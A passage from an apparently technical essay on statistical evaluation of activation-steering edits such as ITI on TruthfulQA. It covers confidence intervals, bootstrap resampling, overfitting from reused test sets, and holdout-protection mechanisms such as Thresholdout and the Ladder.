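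| Data | Observations | Usual interval misses | Nested interval misses | Relative width of nested interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 20 features | 100 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Simulated, 1,000 features | 90 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Simulated, 1,000 features | 200 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Crime rates in US communities | 50 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Crop types from radar images | 100 | 12% | 9% | 1.52 |

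The nested intervals were closer to the target in every row, though still too narrow in some small samples. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) reports similar results for a standard model of survival times, and finds that the method needs many repetitions when there are more features than observations.

The obstacle for an activation edit is the amount of computation. Bates and colleagues used 200 random divisions and about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. Refitting ITI takes little compute, but the edited model has to answer the held-out questions after each refit. With five folds, one division requires 4,085 answers and 200 divisions require 817,000, even with the configuration fixed in advance.

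Bates and colleagues left intervals for the difference between two models to future work. Intervals for a gain over the unedited model should be easier, because that model needs no fitting and the evaluator can treat the difference in grades on each question as the result of a single fitted edit. Nobody has tested how accurate these intervals would be for ITI. ITI has far more questions than most of these examples had observations, which should help, but it also selects from 1,024 heads.

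### What ITI's five runs show

Li and colleagues ran ITI on LLaMA-7B five times and report a standard deviation of 4.95e-02 for the true\*informative score. The column heading gives the unit as percent, but the figures are probably fractions, which would make this standard deviation about 5 points rather than 0.05. The multiple-choice column, where the printed value is 4.35e-03, makes percent implausible. One question is worth 0.12 points, so if a single run had got one more question right than the other four, the standard deviation would already be about 0.05 points, more than ten times the printed value. Read as a fraction, the printed value is an unremarkable 0.4 points.

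The results varied by 5 points beside a gain of 11.8, so Li and colleagues are generous in calling them "quite stable across random seeds". On the same scale, results varied by 0.4 points with a random direction and by 1.1 with the probe's own weights. The unedited model's results hardly varied, because it always picks the most probable next token and so repeats its answers. The variation must therefore come from the edits, presumably because each run split the questions differently and so produced different directions and head rankings.

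The gain on LLaMA-7B is probably still large enough to detect despite this extra uncertainty. At 40% discordance, the paired standard error is about 2.2 points. Adding a run-to-run deviation of 5 points raises it to 5.4 points if the published score came from one run, which makes the gain 2.2 standard errors. If the score is an average of five runs, the standard error is 3.1 points and the gain is 3.8 standard errors. Li and colleagues don't specify which applies. The 32.6-point gain on Alpaca would be large enough either way, unless its runs varied far more. But a single rerun of ITI could easily land 5 points from the published score, so a newer method that beats one such run by 5 points may be ahead because of the split.

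### Reporting each source of variation

Wang points out that repeated runs on the same questions don't measure how much the score would change with other questions. A report on an edit should therefore give the variation from at least four sources separately.

| Source | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Questions | Compute the paired standard error, or resample the questions |
| Splits | Repeat the whole cross-validation with new folds |
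| Seeds | Repeat any random training or answer sampling with the folds fixed |
| Judge | Have another judge grade the same answers, and recompute the gain |

Reporting each source of variation separately also shows how to reduce the uncertainty. Averaging over more splits reduces the variation between splits, but only more questions reduce the variation between questions. If the model samples its answers at random, averaging several answers per question reduces the noise from sampling. Miller advises against making the sampling less random just to reduce noise, because this can change the score. Disagreement between judges is often systematic, so reporting the gain under each judge is clearer than including the disagreement in an error bar. Omitting sources of variation can greatly understate the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026)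 cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

A bootstrap can estimate how much the gain varies with the choice of questions, and it works with any scoring rule. It repeatedly draws a new set of questions from the existing ones and recomputes the gain. It is especially useful when the score is the overall truth rate multiplied by the overall informativeness rate, because that score doesn't give each question the single right-or-wrong grade that McNemar's test needs.

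```
put near-duplicate questions into groups

repeat 10,000 times:
    draw groups with replacement, as many as there are
    take both models' grades for every question drawn
    E = score of the edited model on these questions
    U = score of the unedited model on these questions
    save E - U

95% interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the saved values
```

Drawing both models' grades together keeps the comparison paired, and drawing whole groups prevents near-duplicates from counting as independent evidence. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions shared a passage. The effect on TruthfulQA should be smaller if most of its groups contain a single question.

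This bootstrap reuses grades the evaluator already has, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from refitting the edit. Resampling the questions first and then rerunning the cross-validation would create a new leak unless all copies of a question stay in one fold.

### A narrow interval around a leaked score

None of these intervals corrects for leakage, which shifts their centre. Suppose an edit's true gain is 2 points and leakage adds 3. The measured gain will be around 5 points, and with a standard error of 1.56 points, a nominal 95% interval will contain the true gain only about 52% of the time. Picking the best of 20 equally good configurations could add 1.4 points, which alone would lower the coverage to about 85%.

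If the leak remains, adding questions makes the interval less likely to contain the true gain. With four times as many questions and the same 3-point inflation, the standard error would halve and the interval would contain the true gain only about 3% of the time.

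## What happens when many experiments query the same test set

Nested cross-validation and locked splits protect a score from choices made before anyone sees it. After that, the score can influence the experimenters' next edit and, once published, other researchers' edits too. A request for a score is an adaptive query if it depends on earlier scores from the same dataset. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists common examples, including tuning settings, selecting features, deciding when to stop, and any other decision an analyst makes after looking at a result.

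Leakage can happen across papers. Li and colleagues used all of TruthfulQA to choose how ITI computes a truthful direction, so a team that now holds out half the benchmark and starts from ITI is using a design chosen partly on the held-out questions. That one choice probably does little harm. The danger is a long series of small choices, each made partly because of a lucky score on the same 817 questions.

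### Fixed and adaptive queries

Suppose a researcher writes down $k$ finished edits before scoring any of them on $n$ questions. By a standard bound that Blum and Hardt (2015) give in *The Ladder*, the probability that any of the $k$ scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

On 817 questions, the margin of error is 4.8 points for one edit, 7.1 for 100 and 8.9 for 10,000. It grows only as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ for $k$ edits and $n$ questions, so testing even a very long list of edits widens the margin only modestly if the researcher fixed the list in advance.

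The bound doesn't hold for adaptive queries, because a later edit may reflect chance features of the test questions. In the worst case, the error grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of fixed queries, but can grow in proportion to the number of adaptive queries if the analyst sees exact scores.

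### A high score from random answers

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that reaches the $\sqrt{k/n}$ rate without any knowledge of the subject. It works on a test with two options per question:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random answers and record each list's score.
2. Discard the lists that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, take a majority vote among the remaining lists.
4. Submit the result of the vote.

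The first three steps use scores but not the correct answers. Each answer in a list that scored above 50% is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

The expected gain is easy to work out for a test of 800 questions and 100 random lists. Assume that both options are equally likely to be correct, that the attacker sees exact scores, and that a coin toss settles tied votes. The score of a random list has a standard deviation of 1.77 points, and the lists above 50% average about 51.4%. In symbols, each of their answers is correct with probability

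$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

About half of the lists survive, so roughly $k/2$ of them vote on each question. The expected score of the vote is approximately

$$\Phi\left((2p-1)\sqrt{k/2}\right) = \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $x$. With 100 lists this is 57.9%, a gain of 7.9 points over guessing. On new questions the attacker would still score 50%.

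| Random lists | Expected score of the majority vote | Expected score of the best single list |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57.9% | 54.4% |
| 400 | 65.5% | 55.2% |
| 1,000 | 73.6% | 55.7% |

The last column shows ordinary selection bias from fixed queries, which barely grows after the first hundred lists. The vote keeps improving because it combines information from all the scores. An attacker can raise the expected score further, to 61.1% with 100 lists, by reversing every answer in the lists that scored below 50% instead of discarding them.

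A careful researcher could do something similar to this attack by accident, even on TruthfulQA, where public reference answers make the attack itself unnecessary. Suppose someone tries edits to 20 attention heads one at a time, keeps those that raise the benchmark score, and combines them. If all 20 edits are useless and each changes the grade on a random 1% of the questions, the best single edit would appear to gain about 0.7 points. If the effects of the kept edits simply added up, the combination would appear to gain nearly 3. Real edits interfere with one another, so the total would probably be smaller, but combining several lucky results can inflate a score far more than reporting only the luckiest one.

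### What fresh test sets show

Worst-case theory doesn't predict how much overfitting ordinary research produces. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting on two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. The team repeated the original procedures for collecting and labelling images to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then ran existing models on them.

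Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, the best model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older one dropped from 93.0% to 84.9%. Newer models generally lost less accuracy than older ones. If overfitting to the test set had caused the drops, newer models should have lost more, since their designers had more earlier results to learn from. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a one-point lead on the original test grew to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

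Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They used one pool of photographs to build three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how reliably annotators had matched each image to its label. The average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 2.1, so small differences in how people select images can easily produce drops of the size they saw.

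Recht and colleagues point out that their method would miss score inflation that was about the same for every model. If reuse had inflated the scores of all activation edits equally, their ranking would not change, but every measured gain over the unedited model would be too large.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), avoided the problem of harder questions by using data from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public score after every submission, but see their private score only when the competition ends. A submission that has overfitted should therefore do better on the public part than on the private part.

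The survey covered 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Public and private scores mostly agreed closely, and any overfitting typically changed scores by less than one percentage point. In a competition on predicting insurance purchases, the public scores of the top tenth of submissions were about a point too high. Dwork and colleagues had earlier cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a test set causes overfitting, but they relied on individual cases, and the survey is much better evidence of what usually happens.

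The survey by Roelofs and colleagues offers little reassurance about a benchmark as small as TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, six had fewer public test examples than that, leaving aside one competition for which they give two conflicting sizes. They treat at least three of these six as outliers, with public sets of 90, 209 and 400 examples. This doesn't prove that competitors overfitted, because small test sets also produce larger gaps between public and private scores by chance.

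### Why reuse often does little harm

Reusing a test set may do less harm than expected because researchers keep testing similar models. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and checked how often both were right or both wrong on the same image. The paired models agreed on 85% of images, whereas models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have agreed on 62%. A new model that mostly repeats an old one's successes and failures adds little chance of a high score by luck. The paper's bound implies that ImageNet can reliably test roughly four times as many models when similarity is taken into account.

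Steering experiments probably benefit from this too. Two versions of a model that both score 40% and get the same grade on 80% of the questions agree far more than they would if their successes were independent, when they would match on 52%. Edits to the same model at neighbouring strengths should agree even more. A hundred such edits therefore vary far less than a hundred lists of random answers.

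*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that the number of classes also matters, with overfitting becoming harder as it grows. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one when there are two classes, but leaves 999 possibilities with ImageNet's 1,000. Almost all of a list of random ImageNet labels would also be wrong. TruthfulQA gets little of this protection, because its newer multiple-choice version has two options per question and the judges on the generation track give yes-or-no grades.

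Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers' habits also help. People tend to build on a result only if it clearly beats the previous best, so they ignore most of the small fluctuations that the majority-vote attack exploits. Their scoring mechanism, the Ladder, likewise updates the best score only when a submission clearly beats the previous one.

A related explanation concerns how much information from the test set ends up in a method. If $b$ bits are enough to specify every choice that depended on the test questions, those choices could have produced at most $2^b$ different methods. Dwork and colleagues use this to extend the bound for fixed queries to adaptive ones, with $2^b$ in place of $k$:

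$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln 40}{2n}}$$

If an experimenter uses all 817 questions to pick one of nine combinations of K and alpha, the margin is 6.0 points, slightly more than the 4.8 for a single fixed edit. If the experimenter instead picks any 48 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads by their effect on the benchmark score, describing the choice could take about 275 bits, and the margin would be 34 points. These are worst-case limits, and actual errors should be much smaller. But they show why a simple rule, such as taking the 48 heads with the most accurate probes on separate training questions, is safer than choosing heads by trial and error.

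Choices inherited from earlier papers count toward the total. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which studies AI agents that do machine-learning research, discusses a proposal by Arora and Zhang to measure how long a description an expert would need to reconstruct a model. The expert knows the field but nothing that researchers could have learned by reusing the test set. For TruthfulQA, if a steering method uses an idea that another team selected on the same questions, that idea counts toward the method's description length.

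### Newer experiments on tuning and feedback

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much tuning directly on test data inflates test scores. They used five benchmarks, with eight models for each. In each of 30 runs per model, they drew new training, validation and test sets from a pool of examples, trained the model with 30 random hyperparameter configurations, and picked one configuration by its validation score and one by its test score. The inflation is the difference between the two configurations' test scores. In all, they trained 36,000 models.

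| Benchmark | Examples in the pool | Average inflation, in points | Models that overtook a rival when only they used the test set | Models that changed rank when all used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 60,000 | 0.1–0.2 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 9,594 | 0.2–0.9 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 4,076 | 1.0–1.6 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 4,000 | 0.7–1.6 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
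| RTE (textual inference) | 2,767 | 1.3–2.8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Inflation was generally larger for tasks with smaller pools, although the tasks differ in other ways too. CoLA and MRPC each had two rank changes, in each case because one pair of nearly tied models swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that results tuned on the test set are still useful for comparing models, provided everyone tuned the same way.

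This is somewhat reassuring about comparisons between steering methods, but much less so about an edit's gain over the unedited model. Only the edit is tuned, so the comparison resembles the case in which only one side used the test set, where 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Koleiev and colleagues in which a single model, deliberately tuned on test data, reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties.

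The configurations in these experiments were random and independent, so the inflation comes from selection alone. Fregonara and colleagues warn that a search guided by earlier scores could produce more inflation. Steering research across several papers is closer to a guided search.

More detailed feedback can also make reuse riskier. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyzes benchmarks that report several criteria and let users weight them differently. In part of the range it covers, the extra test data needed to keep results reliable under adaptive reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The paper also reports controlled attacks on four language-model benchmarks, but does not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem. TruthfulQA papers report truthfulness, informativeness, combinations of the two, and multiple-choice scores.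 Anyone who runs the benchmark can also see the result for each question, which reveals far more than a single leaderboard score.

### How far the reassurance applies to TruthfulQA

The evidence from images and Kaggle shows that years of reuse need not ruin a benchmark, but most of those test sets were much larger than TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions. Sampling error is about 3.5 times as large on 817 questions as on CIFAR-10's 10,000 original test images, and nearly eight times as large as on the 50,000 ImageNet images researchers usually test on. An effect too small to notice on those benchmarks could amount to a point or more on TruthfulQA.

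Kaggle competitors also had to infer the hidden labels from their scores, while steering researchers can read every reference answer and often fit their edits on some of them. Held-out folds keep an edit from being fitted on its own test questions, but they can't undo what the researcher learned by reading the questions or earlier papers about them.

On the other hand, most steering papers vary a few familiar components on similar models, so the effective number of queries is well below the number of experiments. For the best of 100 equally good edits scored on all 817 questions, the selection-bias formula gives an inflation of 1.9 points if the edits' scores have a correlation of 0.8, and about 1.0 point if the correlation is 0.95. Guided searches and combined edits could add more. An inflation of a few points is therefore plausible for a heavily tuned method. That could account for much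 of a 3-point gain but very little of ITI's 32.6-point gain on Alpaca. These estimates rest on assumptions, because nobody appears to have measured adaptive overfitting in steering methods.

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions to replicate TruthfulQA's misconceptions category and named the set Retro-Misconceptions. They left out the original questions that had been filtered against GPT-3, because that version of the model is no longer available. They wrote the new questions without language models and checked that people and a trained classifier could barely tell the two sets apart.

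Haimes and colleagues tested 20 models, some of which scored as much as 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-3.5 scored 13.1 points lower, GPT-4 11.1 and Mistral 7B 8.5. They attribute the gaps to TruthfulQA being public, which lets its questions enter training data and influence developers' choices. The new questions might also be slightly harder. They tried to rule this out by comparing scores from three models trained before TruthfulQA's release, but for two of them the uncertainty in the difference was 7 to 8 points. Even so, the largest gaps suggest that TruthfulQA scores can be inflated in a way that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet scores apparently were not.

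They built the replica to test ordinary models and didn't test activation edits on it, so their results don't measure how much of a steering gain comes from adaptive overfitting. Inflation in the underlying model would raise its score with and without the edit, so at least part of it would cancel out when the two scores are subtracted. Someone could now test ITI on the new questions with LLaMA-7B, Alpaca and Vicuna, since all three were released before parts of the replica first appeared online in January 2024.

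Such a test would compare the gain on held-out TruthfulQA questions with the gain on the new ones:

$$\text{inflation of the gain} = g_{\text{old}} - g_{\text{new}}$$

Testing a single edit is unlikely to give a conclusive answer. Even with 817 new questions, if the edit changed 20% of the grades in each set, the test could reliably detect inflation only of about 6.2 points or more. A better design would follow Recht and colleagues and test many edits, published over several years, on both sets. If later edits kept a smaller share of their gains on the new questions than earlier ones did, that would be good evidence that steering methods had adapted to TruthfulQA.

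## Protecting a holdout with differential privacy and the Ladder

A reusable holdout limits how much researchers can learn about a test set from its scores. A curator keeps the test questions private, and researchers submit edits to a mechanism that scores them. One mechanism, Thresholdout, adds random noise, and another, the Ladder, withholds most scores. Both have mathematical guarantees, but these are weak for a test set of 408 questions, half the size of TruthfulQA.

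### Differential privacy

Computer scientists developed differential privacy to protect people whose records are in a database. A procedure is differentially private if replacing any one record barely changes the probability of any output. For a benchmark, the records are the test questions. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two test sets that differ in one question. A procedure $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

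$$\Pr[A(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') \in O]$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$, the output doesn't depend on the questions. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, replacing one question changes any probability by at most about 5%. A looser version of the definition adds a small probability, $\delta$, to the right-hand side.

The usual way to make a score private is to add noise. On $n = 408$ questions graded right or wrong, replacing one question moves the score by at most $1/n$, or about a quarter of a percentage point. If the curator adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $\sigma$, the noise has density proportional to $e^{-|x|/\sigma}$ at $x$. A shift of $1/n$ changes this density by a factor of at most $e^{1/(\sigma n)}$, so the noisy score has $\varepsilon = 1/(\sigma n)$. With $\sigma = 0.02$, or 2 percentage points, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.12.

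Differential privacy suits adaptive research because of two properties that Dwork and colleagues use. If a researcher makes several private queries, the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the queries' $\varepsilon$ values, even when each query depends on earlier answers. Anything the researcher computes from the answers, including the next edit, is also as private as the answers.

A short argument shows why a private answer can't cause much overfitting. Take one holdout question and replace it with a new one from the same source. The researcher now develops an edit without any information about the original question, so the edit's expected grade on that question equals its expected score on new questions. Putting the original question back changes the probability of each possible edit by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The same holds for every holdout question, so on average

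$$E[\text{holdout score}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,E[\text{true score}]$$

If the true score is 40% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the holdout score is at most 42.1% on average, no matter how the researcher uses the answers.

### Thresholdout, step by step

Adding noise to every score uses up the privacy budget quickly, so Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout to use the holdout only when the training score is misleading. The researcher has full access to a training set, and the curator keeps the holdout.

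```
T_noisy = T + Laplace(2σ)

for each edit the researcher submits:
    if B < 1: stop answering
    train = score on the training questions
    hold  = score on the holdout questions
    if |hold - train| > T_noisy + Laplace(4σ):
        B = B - 1
        T_noisy = T + Laplace(2σ)
        return hold + Laplace(σ)
    else:
        return train
```

`T` is the threshold, `B` is the budget, and `Laplace(x)` draws random noise with scale x. If the two scores are close, the curator returns the training score. The researcher could already compute that score, so the only new information is that the holdout score is close to it. If the scores are far apart, the curator returns the holdout score with noise and uses one unit of the budget. The noise in the comparison keeps the researcher from working out the exact holdout score by testing when the answer switches. Implementers should follow the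 pseudocode, because a sentence in the paper's introduction wrongly says that the curator returns the training score with noise when the scores are far apart.

Suppose a researcher tests three steering strengths with a threshold of 4 points, $\sigma$ of 2 points and a budget of 10. The scores and noise in this example are invented.

| Strength | Training score | Holdout score | Gap | Threshold with noise | Answer | Budget left |
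|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41 | 40 | 1 | 5 | 41 | 10 |
| 15 | 52 | 43 | 9 | 8 | 41.5 | 9 |
| 20 | 47 | 45 | 2 | −4 | 46.1 | 8 |

At a strength of 5, the researcher learns only that the training score is about right. At 15, the training score is 9 points too high, and the curator corrects it to within 1.5 points of the holdout score. At 20, the scores nearly agree, but the noise pushes the threshold below zero, which wastes a unit of budget.

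Such false alarms would be common at these settings because the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of about 13 points, three times the threshold. Even if the two scores were identical, a newly drawn threshold would trigger a false alarm about a third of the time.

Small test sets cause a second problem. If an edit scores 40% on average, its scores on two random halves of an 817-question benchmark differ with a standard error of 3.4 points. Much of that difference comes from one half having harder questions, so it would recur with every edit and keep using up the budget. The curator could remove most of this shared difference by comparing gains over the unedited model instead. But a question's contribution to a gain ranges from −1 to 1, so replacing a question can change a gain twice as much as a score, and the same privacy requires twice the noise. Dwork and colleagues also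 suggest a one-sided version that uses budget only when the training score is too high, which would save budget if the holdout happened to be the easier half.

### The experiment on data with no signal

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with labels chosen by coin toss, so no attribute could predict them. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random attributes. The simulated analyst kept an attribute if its correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero on each. From the kept attributes, the analyst took up to 500 with the strongest training correlations and combined them into a classifier by a simple vote.

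With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the ordinary holdout, but fresh data confirmed that its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the analyst didn't overfit the holdout, and the reported accuracy was within about 4 points of the truth. This error is expected because Thresholdout returns the training score whenever the gap between the training and holdout scores is below the threshold, which was 4 points here. The results are averages over 100 runs.

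A calculation reproduces the 63%. An attribute with no signal has about a 5% chance of passing both checks, so about 503 of the 10,000 should pass. Those that pass have an average correlation of about $1.525/\sqrt{n}$ on the holdout, because the selection kept only values beyond one standard deviation. A vote among $k$ of them then has an apparent accuracy of

$$\Phi\left(1.525\sqrt{k/n}\right)$$

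where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, as before. With $k = 500$ and $n = 10{,}000$ this is 63.3%. With 408 questions and 1,024 useless features, one for each head in LLaMA-7B, about 52 would pass and the apparent accuracy would be 71%. The effect on a steering edit should be smaller.

In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried a weak signal. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier, so the protection didn't hide real effects. But the holdout set in both experiments was about 25 times the size of half of TruthfulQA. The experiments also used Gaussian instead of Laplace noise, and less of it than the proofs require. They therefore show that the idea can work on large datasets, but they don't test the formal guarantee.

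### What the guarantee is worth on 408 questions

For a holdout of $n$ questions, Thresholdout has

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2B}{\sigma n}$$

With 408 questions, $\sigma = 0.02$ and a budget of 10, $\varepsilon$ is 2.45, half from the comparisons and half from the noisy scores. Replacing one question could make some outputs almost 12 times as likely, and the inequality for the average holdout score gives an upper limit above 100%, which is useless.

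Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 with the same noise and budget would take 20,000 questions. With only 408, the curator would need to raise $\sigma$ to 0.98, adding noise of about 100 points to scores that range from 0 to 100. Cutting the budget to one unit helps more, because it lowers $\varepsilon$ to 0.245 and so limits the average inflation of a 40% score to about 11 points. But the curator could then correct only one misleading training score.

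Dwork and colleagues' generalization results confirm the figure of 20,000. For each submitted edit's holdout score to be within $\tau$ of its true score with probability $1-\beta$, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \max\left\{\frac{2B}{\sigma\tau},\ \frac{\ln(6/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right\}$$

With $\tau = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the first term is 20,000 and the second is about 1,900. Even without the first term, which accounts for privacy, this bound would require more than twice as many questions as TruthfulQA has.

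These 20,000 questions guarantee only that the holdout scores are accurate, while the answers also contain noise. The paper's main theorem covers the answers, and for that it requires much less noise:

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau}{96\ln(4m/\beta)}$$

where $m$ is the number of queries. For 100 queries and an error of 5 points, $\sigma$ has to be about 0.00006. Less noise means less privacy, so the required holdout grows to about 55 million questions. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the settings in their proofs for direct use. The theorem matters more for how the requirement grows. The number of queries can be exponential in $n$, provided few of them overfit.

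### Tighter bounds

Sample splitting is a simple alternative that gives each query its own set of unused questions. By the standard bound for fixed queries, answering 100 adaptive queries to within 5 points this way would take about 166,000 questions, which is a lot but far fewer than 55 million.

In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2020), Rogers, Srebro and colleagues found that earlier guarantees for noisy answers often failed to beat sample splitting. They derived tighter guarantees for Thresholdout and for a simpler method that adds Gaussian noise to every score. They also proposed Guess and Check, in which the researcher submits a guess for each score with a margin of error. The curator compares the guess with the score on the private holdout and releases the guess unchanged if it is close enough for the margin to be valid. Otherwise the curator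 releases a rounded holdout score, and later margins have to be wider.

The table shows these methods applied to 408 private questions at 95% confidence. Guess and Check uses scores on a separate training half as its guesses.

| Method | Adaptive queries | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One exact score, used once | 1 | 6.7 |
| Sample splitting | 10 | 27 |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 34 |
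| Thresholdout, $\sigma = 0.02$, $B = 10$ | Any number until the budget runs out | Over 100 |
| Guess and Check, if every guess passes | 10 | 10.7 plus the gap between guess and holdout |

Even for a single query, the guaranteed margin with Gaussian noise is five times as wide as the margin for an exact score used once. Guess and Check does best for repeated use, but a failed check raises the minimum margin for later queries. With margins of 15 points, a failure on the fifth query would raise the minimum on the sixth from 10 points to 13. In a test that included deliberately difficult adaptive queries, Rogers and colleagues found that Guess and Check beat the simple baselines only with about 2,000 data points or more.

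These are worst-case limits, and Thresholdout probably protects better than its guarantee implies. Rogers and colleagues attacked both noise methods on 5,000 data points. Their attack on Gaussian noise produced an error within a factor of 2.5 of the proven limit, so that limit can't be lowered much. The error for Thresholdout stayed far below its limit, and the gap grew with the number of queries. In another test with more than 5,000 data points, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 queries with errors below 10 points. None of these tests used only a few hundred questions, and a curator with a holdout that small would be relying on Thresholdout without a useful guarantee.

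Limiting the number of possible answers can work better than adding noise on a small holdout. Dwork and colleagues' second mechanism, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no and stops after a fixed number of failed checks. If a researcher makes up to 20 checks and the curator stops after the first failure, there are at most 21 possible sequences of answers, so adaptivity can raise the chance of a wrong result on any one check by a factor of at most 21. For an error of 10 points on 408 questions, the upper bound on that chance rises from 0.06% to 1.2%, which is still acceptable. For an error of 5 points, the bound is 26% for a single check fixed in advance, and multiplying it by 21 gives a meaningless value above 100%.

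### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt used the same counting argument for the Ladder, which they designed for competition leaderboards. The curator chooses a step $\eta$ and keeps track of the best score published so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than $\eta$, the curator rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publishes it. Otherwise the curator publishes the old best again. With a step of 2 points, if four edits score 44.1%, 45.3%, 47.9% and 46.9% in that order, the curator publishes 44%, 44%, 48% and 48%.

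The Ladder hides the second and fourth scores in this example. The researcher can't plot score against strength, or tell whether the fourth edit was one point below the best score so far or thirty. The Ladder therefore suits a final comparison better than a search for the right settings, and the researcher has to do that search on other questions.

In return, the best published score stays accurate however the researcher chooses the submissions. After $k$ submissions its error is, with high probability, at most of the order of

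$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

so the error grows far more slowly with the number of submissions than the $\sqrt{k/n}$ possible with exact scores. No mechanism can do better than about $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, even for submissions fixed in advance.

The constants again matter on a small benchmark. For 100 submissions on 408 questions, Blum and Hardt's full bound limits the error only to about 45 points at 95% confidence, even with the best step size. Reducing that limit to 5 points would take about 280,000 questions.

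The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's experiments. Their version automatically sets the step to $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the question-by-question difference between the new submission and the current best. If an edit changes 20% of the grades, the step is about 2.2 percentage points on 408 questions. They tested it on 4,000 labels against a majority-vote attack adapted to the Ladder, and the bias was no larger than expected by chance for the best of many random submissions. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by chance, so the attacker has few records to combine. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. They describe their rule for the step as mainly heuristic, because its significance test assumes that submissions don't depend on earlier results.

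The guarantee covers one sequence of submissions. If each team has its own Ladder, people with several accounts can combine what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that keeping the error within $\epsilon$ when a participant has $M$ accounts requires on the order of $M/\epsilon^3$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For an error of 5 percentage points ($\epsilon = 0.05$), that is on the order of 8,000 examples per account. A single Ladder shared by all teams avoids this problem, but a team with the second-best edit learns little about how well its edit performs.

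Publishing several scores also weakens the protection. The attacks in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* used stored results from language-model benchmarks. The attacker submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models answers each question, then combined the most successful rules by majority vote. One version of the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score, while the other published a submission's scores on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

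| Leaderboard for HELM Capabilities | False winners with no minimum step | False winners with a step of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall records only | 56.0% | 8.4% |
| Scores for each task | 93.2% | 66.8% |

HELM Capabilities combines five language-model tests. A false winner is a final submission that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. Requiring a small minimum improvement before each update nearly eliminated false winners when the leaderboard showed only the best overall score so far, but most attacks still succeeded when it showed the score for each task. The paper proposes a "Frontier Ladder", which adds noise and updates only when a submission clearly improves the best result under some weighting of the tasks. For a private benchmark scored like TruthfulQA, publishing only the combined true\*informative score would be safer than also publishing truthfulness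 and informativeness separately.

### Limits on any mechanism

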